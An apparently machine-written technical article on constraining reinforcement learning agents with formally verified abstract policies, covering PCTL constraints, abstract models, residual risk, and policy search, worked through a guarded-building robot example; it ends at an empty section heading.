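# Constraining Reinforcement Learning Agents with Policies Verified on Abstract Models, and the Risk That Remains

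## Reinforcement learning, abstract models and probabilistic constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to prefer actions that bring in more numerical reward. This does not guarantee safe behaviour, either during learning or afterwards. To provide a guarantee, a designer can build a small, simplified model of the task (an abstract model), search it for a plan of action that provably meets a safety requirement, and forbid the agent any action that contradicts the plan. The agent then learns as usual within those limits. However, the proof covers only the abstract model, while the agent acts in the full task, which has far more states and which the designer may know only in part. How much of the guarantee still holds in the full task?

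### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, T, R). S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. The name comes from the Markov property, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Mason (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, gives a four-state communication protocol as an example. After starting up, the program can wait, with a penalty of 1, or send a message. Sending succeeds with probability 0.99. If it fails, the program has to restart, with a penalty of 10.

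A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted in this total, so a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A designer who knows T and R can compute the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning is used when one or both are unknown.

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

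Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state just reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes. Suppose every entry for the protocol starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The first time a message fails, the entry for "send" stays at zero, because sending gives a reward of zero and the entries for the state after the failure are still zero. The agent then restarts and receives a reward of −10, so the entry for "restart" drops to −1. At the second failure, the entry for "send" moves to 0.1 × 0.99 × (−1) = −0.099. Over many repetitions, the table comes to reflect consequences many steps ahead.

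Q-learning requires the agent to try actions whose value it does not know. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. In practice, people stop training when the policy looks good enough. This matters for safety because random actions can take the agent somewhere dangerous during training, and the convergence theorem does not guarantee that a policy from a finite training run is optimal.

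### Rewards and probability limits

The obvious way to make an agent careful is to punish it, by subtracting some amount c from its reward whenever something bad happens. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes. The cautious route earns 2 points on average and ends in capture with probability 0.1. The middle route earns 2.8 points with a capture probability of 0.2, and the bold route 4 points with a capture probability of 0.3. The owner will put up with capture at a probability of 0.25 but no more, so of these three the middle route is the one to take. An agent that maximises expected reward compares 2 − 0.1c, 2.8 − 0.2c and 4 − 0.3c. For the middle route to beat the bold one, c has to be above 12; for it to beat the cautious one, c has to be below 8. No penalty does both. As c rises past 10 the agent jumps from the bold route straight to the cautious one, and the owner's figure of 0.25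 appears nowhere in the calculation. (A weighted coin toss between the bold and cautious routes would do better still, but Q-learning normally ends with one fixed action per state.)

If the owner cared only about making capture as rare as possible, a reward would be enough. The agent would receive 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so its expected reward would equal the probability of reaching the goal. The difficulty arises when a probability must stay within a limit while the agent pursues something else. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* that a reinforcement learning agent maximises its reward and cannot keep it within a specified range.

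The thesis also describes practical problems with penalties. The designer has to know in advance which states are unsafe. Finding the right size for a penalty takes trial and error, and more of it when safety and the task conflict. A requirement about the order of events may need extra features in the state so that a penalty can be attached, which makes the learning problem bigger. Mason also points out that expected reward is an average, so a policy that does very well on most runs and fails badly on some can score as well as a consistent one.

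### Computing a probability

A probability limit therefore needs a calculation of its own. Once a policy has fixed the action in every state, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain: a set of states with a probability for each move between them. The most useful quantity to compute is the reachability probability, the probability that a run starting in a given state sooner or later enters a target state. Call it x(s). It equals 1 in a target state and 0 in any state from which no path leads to the target. For every other state it is the average of the values one step ahead, weighted by the probabilities P(s, s′) of the moves:

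x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

Three states are enough to show the method: *doorway*, *goal* and *captured*. At each time step a robot in the doorway stays where it is with probability 0.5, gets through to the goal with probability 0.4, and falls into the hands of the guards with probability 0.1. Goal and captured are both final. So x(goal) = 1, x(captured) = 0, and for the doorway

x = 0.5x + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0

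which gives 0.5x = 0.4 and x = 0.8.

A larger chain has one such equation per state. A computer can solve the equations together, or start from zero and apply them repeatedly, which for the doorway yields 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on towards 0.8. Each value is the probability of reaching the goal within that number of steps, so the probability of reaching it within four steps is 0.75.

A probabilistic model checker, such as the PRISM program that Mason and his colleagues use, determines whether a model satisfies a requirement. It covers the entire state space, whereas a simulation would only sample some runs, so its answer is correct for the model, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Given an MDP with its choices still open, PRISM returns the lowest and highest values that any policy could produce. For the communication protocol, the lowest expected cost of delivering a message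 is about 0.10, for a program that never waits. The highest is infinite, because a program can wait for ever.

Designers write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It starts from labels that are true or false in each state, such as *goal* or *RoomA*, and combines them with "and" and "not" (¬). Then come operators about the future. "F goal" is true of a run that reaches the goal at some point, and "F≤20 goal" of a run that does so within 20 steps. "a U b", read "a until b", is true of a run that reaches a state where b holds, with a true at every step before it. The operator P puts a limit on the probability of such runs. Two examples:

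P≥0.75 [ F goal ]

In words: the probability of eventually reaching the goal is at least 0.75.

P≥0.95 [ ¬RoomA U goal ]

The formula says that the probability of reaching the goal without entering room A on the way is at least 0.95. A robot that avoids room A but never reaches the goal counts as a failure, because "until" requires it to get there eventually.

The robot in the doorway satisfies the first formula by a margin of 0.05. Writing "P=?" in place of a limit makes the model checker return the probability itself. A second operator, R, works the same way for expected rewards and costs, so R>2 [ F goal ] requires an expected reward of more than 2 by the time the goal is reached. Mason and colleagues use the first and last formulas as the two constraints in their main example, in which a robot collects flags in a building guarded by cameras and its owners want to recover it.

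The full task, or low-level model, is usually too big to check in the same way. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so forty of them make about a trillion. Model checking also needs the transition probabilities, and an agent often has to learn because nobody knows them. The designer therefore uses an abstract model, which merges many low-level states into one (every position in a room becomes "in the room") and replaces single steps with longer courses of action, called options, such as "go to the next room". A policy for this smaller model is called an abstract policy, and a model checker can check it.

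### Origins

Assured reinforcement learning combines earlier ideas. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a policy for low-level actions, plus a set of states in which it may start and a probability, for each state, of stopping there. An option for opening a door, for instance, consists of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it; it is available only where there is a door, and it stops when the door is open. Marthi (2007), in *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, used abstractions of both states and actions to reshape the reward so that the agent learned faster. To guarantee that an agent meets a specification, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, treated the environment as an opponent in a game, computed a strategy that allows many or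 all of the ways to satisfy the specification, and let the agent learn an unknown reward within that strategy. They believed they were the first to tackle this problem. Their specification has to hold whatever the opponent does, so it contains no probabilities. Mason and his colleagues at York then combined abstract models, PCTL and learning under the name "assured reinforcement learning", beginning with a workshop paper in August 2016. A year later Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted to learning agents an existing device called a shield, which blocks or corrects unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the agent alone. More recent work on shields includes *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

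These approaches differ in what they require of the abstract model. Alshiekh and colleagues need it to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real environment can do. Such a model can be crude, and can even omit probabilities, without allowing a violation. A constraint like P≥0.75 [ F goal ] requires more of the model, because whether a policy satisfies it depends on the model's probabilities.

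### Residual risk

The York group describes the behaviour its agents learn as guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, provided certain conditions hold. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, in *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications*, require that the abstract model contain all the information the abstract policy needs to carry over to the low-level task, and that this information be accurate. If either condition fails, the policy may not provide the verified level of safety. The paper on formally verified abstract policies adds that the agent must train long enough to find an optimal policy, since a suboptimal one may break the constraint.

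Residual risk is the probability that the agent violates the constraint in the low-level task even though the abstract policy passed verification. It excludes failures that the constraint permits. A robot under P≥0.75 [ F goal ] can fail one mission in four and still comply. It violates the constraint if its true probability of reaching the goal is below 0.75, which is a fixed fact for a particular trained robot in a particular building. The residual risk then reflects the designer's uncertainty about the building and the randomness of training and testing. If a constraint rules out an event entirely, one occurrence is a violation, so the residual risk also includes the chance that the event occurs during a run.

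The remaining risk has four sources. First, the abstract model may be wrong. If the real robot in the doorway gets through with probability 0.35 per step and is captured with probability 0.15, its chance of reaching the goal is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, and a policy that passed at 0.8 on the abstract model fails the constraint. Second, the agent may misread its state and follow limits meant for another part of the building. Third, the agent may not learn a good enough policy. For example, it may settle on a spot in the doorway where the camera sees it clearly if training stops before it finds a better one. Fourth, a statistical estimate may be wrong, whether the designer used data to estimate the model's probabilities or a sample of runs to check the finished agent. For example, a robot whose true probability of reaching the goal is 0.7 will still reach it in at least 75 of 100 test runs about one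 time in six.

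## Building the abstract model

The designer builds the abstract model before the agent starts to learn. The designer chooses the features that the constraint depends on, decides which low-level states to merge, defines the options, and fills in the transition probabilities. The last step is the hardest because the correct probabilities depend partly on what the agent will learn to do.

### The guarded building

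Mason and colleagues took the layout of their guarded building from a well-known test problem for reinforcement learning and added security cameras at some of the doorways. The robot starts in hall A. Its mission ends when it reaches the goal area or when a camera detects it, which leads to its capture.

| Location | Flags | Doorways to |
|---|---|---|
| Hall A (start) | none | room A, room D, hall B |
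| Hall B | none | hall A, room B, room C |
| Room A | A | hall A |
| Room B | B | hall B |
| Room C | C | hall B, room E |
| Room D | D | hall A, goal |
| Room E | E and F | room C |

Each camera is less reliable towards the edge of its field of view. A guarded doorway therefore has three strips: one in direct view, one in partial view and a "hidden" one, where the camera can still detect the robot but does so least often. The next table gives the probability that the camera detects the robot on each crossing, in either direction.

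| Guarded doorway | Direct view | Partial view | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall A – room A | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Hall B – room B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hall B – room C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Room C – room E | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The robot starts without any of this information. Its two constraints are P≥0.75 [ F goal ] and R>2 [ F goal ], where collecting a flag and reaching the goal each count 1. The owners set the second constraint because a robot that takes no risks would collect too few flags. This constraint rules out the safest mission, in which the robot walks from hall A through room D to the goal without passing a camera, because that mission earns exactly 2, for flag D and the goal. To earn more, the robot has to enter at least one guarded room and come out again.

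### Features and states

The designer keeps every feature that affects whether the constraints hold and drops the rest. For the robot, the York group kept the locations, the doorways between them, the detection probabilities, and the flags collected so far, but dropped the robot's exact position within a room or hall. The seven locations would be enough for the first constraint alone, but the second also requires the flags. The model must record which flags the robot holds, not just how many, because a second visit to room B earns nothing.

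The state mapping z assigns each low-level state s to an abstract state z(s). For example, if the robot holds flags C and D, every position in hall A maps to the same abstract state, "in hall A with flags C and D".

Six flags allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The low-level model has 14,976 states, which is 234 × 64, so the building presumably has 234 positions. Merging these into seven locations leaves 7 × 64 = 448 abstract states. On average, one abstract state replaces about 33 low-level states.

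The modeller must also decide how to represent rewards. During learning, the agent receives a reward of −1 when it is captured, but PRISM does not accept negative rewards. In the PRISM code in Mason's thesis, capture carries no penalty, and a captured robot still gets credit for the flags it had collected. The second constraint therefore limits a slightly different quantity from the one the agent maximises.

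### Options

At the low level, the robot's four actions are steps north, south, east and west. The abstract model has one option for each doorway out of a location, such as "go to room A". The robot has three options in each hall, two in rooms C and D, and one in rooms A, B and E, where it can only go back the way it came. It therefore has a choice in four of the seven locations, which account for 4 × 64 = 256 abstract states.

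To carry out "go to room E", the robot has to walk to the doorway, cross it and find both flags inside. But in the abstract model, the robot holds a room's flags as soon as it enters. The designer assumes that the agent will learn to pick up everything in a room before it leaves.

The York robot learns how to carry out each of these options, whereas the options that Sutton and his co-authors defined come with a low-level policy. The designer therefore has to assign probabilities to behaviour the robot has not learned yet.

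### Transition probabilities

Mason and his colleagues define the abstract transition probabilities as a weighted average over the merged states:

T̄(s̄, o, s̄′) = Σ w(s) · Σ P(s′ | s, o)

The first sum runs over all low-level states s that map to the abstract state s̄, and the second over all low-level states s′ that map to s̄′. P(s′ | s, o) is the probability that option o, started in s, ends in s′. The weight w(s) reflects how often the agent is in s when it is somewhere in s̄, and the weights within each abstract state add up to 1.

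Suppose the robot in hall A always starts the option "go to room A" from one of three positions, each facing one strip of the doorway, and walks straight ahead. The probability of capture is 0.18, 0.12 or 0.06, depending on the position. If it starts from the direct-view position 20% of the time, the partial-view position 30% of the time and the hidden one 50% of the time, the abstract probability of capture is

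0.2 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.102

The correct figure is 0.12 for a robot that uses all three equally often and 0.06 for one that always uses the hidden strip.

This makes the construction circular. The designer needs the weights to find the abstract policy, but the weights depend on the policy the agent will learn, which in turn depends on the limits set by the abstract policy. The weights can also depend on the past. A robot entering hall B from room C stands in a different part of the hall from one entering from hall A, but the model uses one average for both.

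The York group assumes that the agent will find the safest crossing, so it uses only the hidden-view probabilities, which puts all the weight on the hidden strip. It also assumes that the designer knows how well each camera covers its hidden strip but not where the strip is, since the agent has to discover that. If the trained robot crosses anywhere else, the abstract model understates its risk of capture.

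A cautious designer might prefer the direct-view figures, but then no abstract policy with one fixed option per state would satisfy both constraints. Even the least dangerous guarded trip, into room B or room C and back, would succeed with probability 0.85² ≈ 0.72, which is below 0.75. With the partial-view figures, the same trip would succeed with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The designer could also give each probability as an interval, such as 0.06 to 0.18 for the doorway to room A.

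The York group made the same kind of assumption in their other case study, a simulated system that guides a person with dementia through washing their hands. The agent learns which voice the person responds to best, out of several that differ in gender, sternness and volume. The abstract model contains only the probabilities for the best voice, so it is accurate only if the agent finds that voice. At the first stage of the task, for example, the person fails to make progress with probability 0.36 without a prompt and 0.0864 with one. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, according to how difficult each part of the task seemed.

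### Exact abstractions

The weights stop mattering if all the merged states behave alike. An abstraction is exact if any two low-level states s₁ and s₂ with the same abstract state satisfy

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a)

for every action a and every abstract state s̄′, where both sums run over the low-level states s′ that map to s̄′. In words, the same action has the same probability of leading to each abstract state, whichever of the merged states the agent is in. The average in the transition formula is then an average of equal numbers, and any weights give the same result.

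Merging all the positions in a room is not exact for single steps, because a step north may take the robot into room A from just below the doorway but not from the middle of the hall. Using options instead of steps fixes this, since "go to room A" leads to the doorway from anywhere in the hall. The three strips remain a problem, because the probability of capture depends on which one the robot crosses. The designer could define a separate option for each strip, but would then have to know where the strips are.

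*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) presents a learning algorithm that relies on an exact model of the features relevant to safety. The constraint limits the expected total cost over a fixed number of steps, so merged states must also have the same cost for each action. If capture costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the constraint limits the probability of capture. The agent receives the safety model before it starts, but it does not know the full transition probabilities or the rewards.

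They also give a procedure for choosing the features when a list of variables describes each state and the designer knows which variables influence which. The designer starts with the variables that directly determine the cost, adds every variable that influences one of these within one time step, and repeats until none are left to add. These variables make up the abstract state. For a robot arm that must not overheat, they might include how often the motor ran in the last hour but not the position of the target. An expert could describe how the motor heats up without knowing much about the rest of the task.

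A model can be exact for safety and still leave out information that the agent needs to earn rewards. In one of the paper's test tasks, the agent's first move takes it to state 1 with probability 0.9 or state 2 with probability 0.1. It then chooses between actions *a* and *b*, with a limit of 0.1 on expected cost. In both states, *a* has a cost of 1 and *b* has a cost of 0, so the safety model merges the two states. But the action that earns a reward of 1 is *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2.

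A policy based on the merged state can choose *a* at most 10% of the time, so its expected reward is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A policy that distinguishes the two states can always choose *b* in state 2, where *b* has no cost and brings the reward, and use the whole cost allowance in state 1 by choosing *a* one time in nine. This raises the expected reward to 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 = 0.2.

AlwaysSafe therefore uses two policies. The policy based on the abstract model stays within the limit from the first episode because the abstraction is exact. While the agent follows it, the algorithm collects data about the full task and keeps a set of all transition models that are still plausible. It switches to a policy based on the full states only if the expected cost would stay within the limit under every model in the set. If a candidate policy fails this test, one version of the algorithm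 plans again with a stricter limit. In the two test tasks where the safety model was smaller than the full one, this version reached the best possible reward without breaking the constraint.

The third test task was a walk along a cliff on a 4 × 6 grid. The cost depended on both coordinates, so the procedure kept both, and the safety model was as large as the full model. An exact abstraction can therefore require so many features that it is no smaller than the full model.

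The proof that AlwaysSafe respects the limit with high probability covers only exact safety models. Simão and colleagues leave approximate models to future work. In the guarded building, a model with one state for each combination of location and flags would not be exact, so the proof would not cover it.

### Models learned from data

The methods described so far require someone to write the model by hand. Mason describes this as a job for an expert in PRISM's modelling language and lists automation as future work. Several other methods estimate the model from recorded runs, and they differ in how much the designer still has to supply.

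Automata learning produces the states as well as the probabilities. The input is a set of runs, each a sequence of actions and designer-chosen labels such as *hall* or *captured*. A typical algorithm arranges the runs in a tree, where each node represents one history and stores counts of what happened next. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their continuations. The output is a small MDP or Markov chain in which the agent's abstract state depends on its history of labels. The method assumes that a finite model can describe the process and that the runs cover all of it. If there are too few runs, the test can miss the difference between a dangerous history and a harmless one, and the algorithm then merges them.

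Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, train a model to compress the task using low-level transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An encoder learns to map low-level states to abstract states. The training objective measures how well the model reconstructs the low-level state, the reward and the action from the abstract states. It also penalizes any mismatch between the abstract state that the encoder assigns to the real next state and the one that the abstract model predicted. Reducing this mismatch brings the abstraction closer to being exact.

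The output is an abstract MDP and a simplified version of the agent's policy that works on abstract states. The paper's term for this step is distillation. Training uses transitions that some policy produced, so a small average mismatch between the abstract model and the original environment is weak evidence that the model is accurate in parts of the task that this policy rarely visits.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) builds Markov chains from the recorded behaviour of agents, including agents controlled by large language models. The designer supplies the state mapping as a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and the abstract state is the list of answers. The designer also rules out impossible moves, such as a crashed car reaching its destination. The program then counts how often each abstract state leads to each of the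 others. In an example with a household robot, the state "in the kitchen, stove off" occurs 184 times and leads to "in the kitchen, stove on" 31 times, which gives a probability of about 0.17.

A move that is possible but never occurs in the data would get a probability of zero, and the model checker would treat it as impossible. To avoid this, the program adds 1 to the count of every possible move:

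P(s̄′ | s̄) = (n(s̄, s̄′) + 1) / (n(s̄) + k)

Here n(s̄, s̄′) is the number of recorded moves from s̄ to s̄′, n(s̄) is the total number of recorded moves out of s̄, and k is the number of different moves possible from s̄. If four moves are possible from the kitchen state, a move that was never recorded gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.005.

Some rules need the abstract state to track time. One traffic rule in the paper requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds after the light turns green, if nothing is in the way. The abstract state includes a countdown of 100 control cycles, each a tenth of a second long. If the countdown runs out before the car moves, the model enters a violation state. Following the rule means never reaching that state.

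While the agent runs, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current abstract state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes, for instance by adding a warning to the language model's prompt. In a test on household tasks, such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as without the monitor.

If the abstract states form a Markov chain, then with enough data the calculated probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true one, at a chosen level of confidence. The number of observations required depends on how strongly small errors in single transitions affect the result for a whole run. For the driving tasks this number was prohibitively large, so Wang and colleagues used plain frequencies, without the added counts, and recorded only 30 runs per scenario. They acknowledge that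 this is far too few to certify the model. The monitor still warned before every violation in the seven scenarios they report, although the average lead time ranged from 0.01 to 39 seconds, depending on the scenario and the threshold.

Counting recorded moves gives the averages the right weights for the agent that produced the data, because states the agent visits often contribute more observations. But the resulting model is a Markov chain, with the agent's choices built into the probabilities. A model checker can use it to predict what this agent will do, but not to compare the options the agent might have taken. To choose an abstract policy, the designer would need an MDP, with separate counts for each option. Once the abstract policy restricts the agent, the agent will spend its time in different states, so the recorded frequencies may no longer be right.

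## Finding and verifying an abstract policy

The abstract model does not specify which option the robot takes in each state. To find choices that satisfy both constraints, the York group used a program to generate policies at random and PRISM to check each one.

### Fixing the options

The PRISM code in Mason's thesis represents each choice as a parameter whose value selects an action. In hall A, 1 means "go to room A", 2 means "go to room D" and 3 means "go to hall B". Hall A has 64 parameters, one for each combination of flags. If the parameter for hall A with no flags is 1, the robot reaches room A and flag A with probability 0.94, and the guards capture it with probability 0.06. If the parameter is 2, the robot reaches room D and flag D with probability 1. Once all 256 parameters are set, the model is a Markov chain, and PRISM can compute the probability of reaching the goal and the expected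 reward.

An abstract policy for the building is therefore a list of 256 parameters. For each combination of flags there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 ways to set the options in the two halls, room C and room D, which makes 36⁶⁴, or about 4 × 10⁹⁹, possible policies. These produce far fewer different behaviours, because with its options fixed the robot follows a single route for as long as it stays free, and only the parameters along that route matter. The most rewarding route that the York group used depends on nine parameters. The other 247 can take any value, so about 10⁹⁶ of the possible policies produce that same route.

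### The search algorithm

The algorithm of Mason and colleagues maintains a set of the best policies found so far, which is empty at the start. It repeats four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate policies.
2. Check each candidate against every constraint with PRISM, and discard it if it fails any of them.
3. Compare a candidate that passes with the policies in the set, and remove those it dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.
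4. Add the candidate to the set, unless a policy already there dominates it.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when the set has not changed for several rounds. In the building, the objectives are the probability of reaching the goal and the expected reward, the same two quantities that the constraints limit. Suppose the set contains a policy with a probability of 0.88 and an expected reward of 2.82. A candidate with 0.90 and 2.85 replaces it. A third policy with 0.78 and 4.50 is riskier but earns more, so it joins the second one in the set.

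The policies that remain at the end approximate the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. They only approximate it because the algorithm compares each policy only with others it has tried. A person then picks one of the remaining policies.

### Results of the two searches

The York group ran the search on both of its tasks, with 10,000 random candidates each.

| | Guarded building | Hand-washing |
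|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 256 | 13 |
| Distinct safe results | 14 | 786 |
| First safe policy | 47th candidate | 4th candidate |
| Last new safe result | 1,762nd candidate | 9,977th candidate |
| Average time per candidate | 272 milliseconds | 11.4 milliseconds |
| Total time | 45.3 minutes | 114 seconds |

In the hand-washing task, the system must call a human caregiver with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The lower limit is there so that the person sees the caregiver regularly. Within these limits, the designers want as few calls and voice prompts as possible. Twelve of the parameters specify how many mistakes the person may make before the system starts prompting at each stage, and the last sets how many mistakes the person may make before the system calls the caregiver. Using thresholds keeps the number of parameters small, but it excludes some policies, such as one that prompts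 after two mistakes and stops prompting after five.

The figures of 14 and 786 count distinct pairs of values for the two objectives, not all the safe policies among the 10,000. Mason and colleagues wrote in 2017 that only 14 of the candidates for the building satisfied the constraints, but the thesis explains that the search found other safe policies and discarded them because their values matched those of one of the 14.

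Safe policies are probably common in this model. A robot that visits room A, returns, and leaves through room D satisfies both constraints, and this route depends on only three parameters. If every option is equally likely, one in 18 random policies follows it. At that rate, more than 500 of the 10,000 candidates should have been safe, and the first one appeared later than expected.

The third-to-last row of the table matters more for the quality of the result. In the building, the final 8,000 candidates added nothing new. In the hand-washing task, new safe results were still appearing when the search stopped, so a longer run might have found better trade-offs.

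### Checking three policies by hand

Mason selected three policies for the building and called them A, B and C. He reports probabilities of reaching the goal of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.78, with expected rewards of 2.85, 3.62 and 4.5. Readers can work out the routes from these numbers and the camera probabilities for the hidden strips.

All three policies start by collecting flag D, which carries no risk. Under policy A, the robot then visits either room B or room C (the probabilities are the same for both) and leaves. It crosses one guarded doorway twice, with a detection probability of 0.05 each time, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. Under policy B, it visits both rooms, which takes four such crossings, so the probability is 0.95⁴ = 0.8145. Under policy C, it goes through room C to room E and back, which takes two crossings at 0.05 and two at 0.07, so the probability is 0.95²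 × 0.93² = 0.7806.

The expected reward is the sum of the probabilities of collecting each item. For policy C, flag D contributes 1 and flag C contributes 0.95. Flags E and F together contribute 2 × 0.95 × 0.93 = 1.767, and the goal contributes 0.7806. The total is 4.50, as reported.

The same arithmetic applies to every other sensible route. The robot has to pass through room D to reach the goal, so it always loses some reward by leaving flag D until later. The next table assumes that it takes flag D first and visits the guarded rooms in the most rewarding order.

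| Guarded rooms visited | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | fails the reward constraint |
| A | 0.8836 | 2.82 | policy A dominates it |
| B or C | 0.9025 | 2.85 | policy A |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.7974 | 3.60 | policy B dominates it |
| B and C | 0.8145 | 3.62 | policy B |
| C and E | 0.7806 | 4.50 | policy C |
| A, B and C | 0.7197 | 4.29 | fails the probability constraint |

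Every remaining combination is riskier than the one in the last row. Policies A, B and C therefore make up the whole Pareto front for policies with one fixed option per state, and the random search found all three.

The rewards in the table follow the thesis code, in which a captured robot keeps credit for its flags. According to the 2017 paper, a captured robot loses its flags and receives −1. Under the paper's rule, the three policies would earn 2.61, 3.07 and 3.68, all still above 2.

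The choice between the policies depends on how much the owners value the robot. Moving from policy A to policy C lowers the probability of getting the robot back by 0.12 and raises the expected reward by 1.65. Policy A is therefore better if the owners value the robot at more than about 13.5 flags, and otherwise policy C is. Policy B is never the best by this measure, but it suits owners who require a minimum probability of getting the robot back, such as 0.8.

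### When the search fails

In four of 30 later experiments on altered versions of the building, the search found no safe policy. Mason notes that there may have been none, or so few that the search missed them.

Random search cannot distinguish an impossible task from one whose safe policies are rare. If 10,000 uniformly random candidates all fail, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 policies are safe. But there are 4 × 10⁹⁹ policies, so about 10⁹⁶ could still be safe. Policy C's route is this rare. A random policy follows it with probability 1/3,888, so 10,000 random candidates would miss it about 8% of the time. If the owners had required an expected reward above 4.4, policy C's route would have been the only acceptable fixed one, and a designer whose candidates all missed it could have concluded that the task was impossible.

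Mason and colleagues allow for other ways of proposing candidates. Hill climbing changes a good policy slightly and keeps the change if it helps. A genetic algorithm maintains a population of policies, combines the better ones and adds random changes. Either could find rare policies faster because it builds on earlier successes, but they tested only random search. In the building, both methods would waste time on parameters that make no difference. If the robot is following policy C, changing one parameter at random has no effect in 247 cases out of 256. Changing only the parameters on the current route would waste less time. None of these methods can prove that no safe policy exists, however long they run.

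### Exact methods

An exact method treats the search over all policies as one optimisation problem. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) studies whether a single policy for an MDP can satisfy several properties, each with a required probability. The paper shows that an approximate Pareto curve can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the model.

The standard approach is linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are y(s̄, o), the expected number of times that the robot takes option o in abstract state s̄. The robot must leave each state as often as it arrives there:

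Σ y(s̄, o) = start(s̄) + Σ y(s̄′, o) · T̄(s̄′, o, s̄)

The first sum runs over the options in s̄, and the second over all states s̄′ and their options. The term start(s̄) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others. Since the robot reaches the goal at most once, the expected number of arrivals equals the probability of reaching it, so P≥0.75 [ F goal ] becomes a linear inequality. The expected reward is also a weighted sum of the unknowns. For the building, this gives 832 unknowns and 448 equations, a small problem for a modern solver. To turn a solution into a policy, the designer divides each y(s̄, o) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of choosing option o there.

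If the program has no solution, no policy satisfies the constraints in the abstract model. A failed random search cannot prove this. If the program has a solution, the policy may need to choose between options at random. For example, the previous section showed that no policy with fixed options satisfies both constraints with the direct-view camera figures. But the robot could satisfy both by collecting flag D and then tossing a fair coin to decide whether to leave at once or visit room B first. It would reach the goal with probability 0.86, and its expected reward would be 2.29.

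Random choices also improve on the York policies under the original hidden-view figures. Suppose the robot collects flag D, then leaves at once on 56% of missions and follows policy C on the rest. It is as safe as under policy A, but its expected reward is 3.11 instead of 2.85. If it follows policy C on about 85% of missions, it is as safe as under policy B, and its expected reward is 4.11 instead of 3.62. The highest expected reward allowed by the 0.75 limit is about 4.76. The robot achieves this by following policy C until it is back in hall B with its flags, then visiting room B with probability 0.40 before leaving.

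Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, use the geometry behind these examples. Choosing between two policies by tossing a biased coin can give any point on the straight line between their results, so the set of achievable results is convex. Their method gives each objective a weight and finds the policy with the highest weighted sum by value iteration, the repeated updating that computed the doorway probability in the first section. This yields one point on the edge of the set and a line beyond which no policy can reach. The method tries further weights until the designer's required pair of values either falls beyond one of the lines, which makes it impossible, or lies within the region spanned by the points, which makes it achievable.

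For the building, a high weight on safety produces the route with no guarded rooms, and a somewhat lower one produces policy C. No choice of weights produces policy A or policy B, because the mixtures above do better than both. On a large set of test problems, Forejt and colleagues' method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large. It also covers constraints with a time limit, which linear programming handles badly.

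The York group did not compare its search with these methods, but it had a practical reason to want fixed options. Its abstract policy removes actions from the learner's choice. If the policy requires a coin toss between leaving and visiting room B, both options have to stay open, and a learner that maximises reward will normally settle on one of them instead of choosing at random. The designer could require fixed options by adding a yes-or-no variable to the optimisation problem for each option in each state. The resulting integer program can still prove that no fixed policy works, but it is much harder to solve in general. It makes sense to run the linear program first, since there is no point in searching for a fixed policy if the linear program has no solution.

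### The scope of the proof

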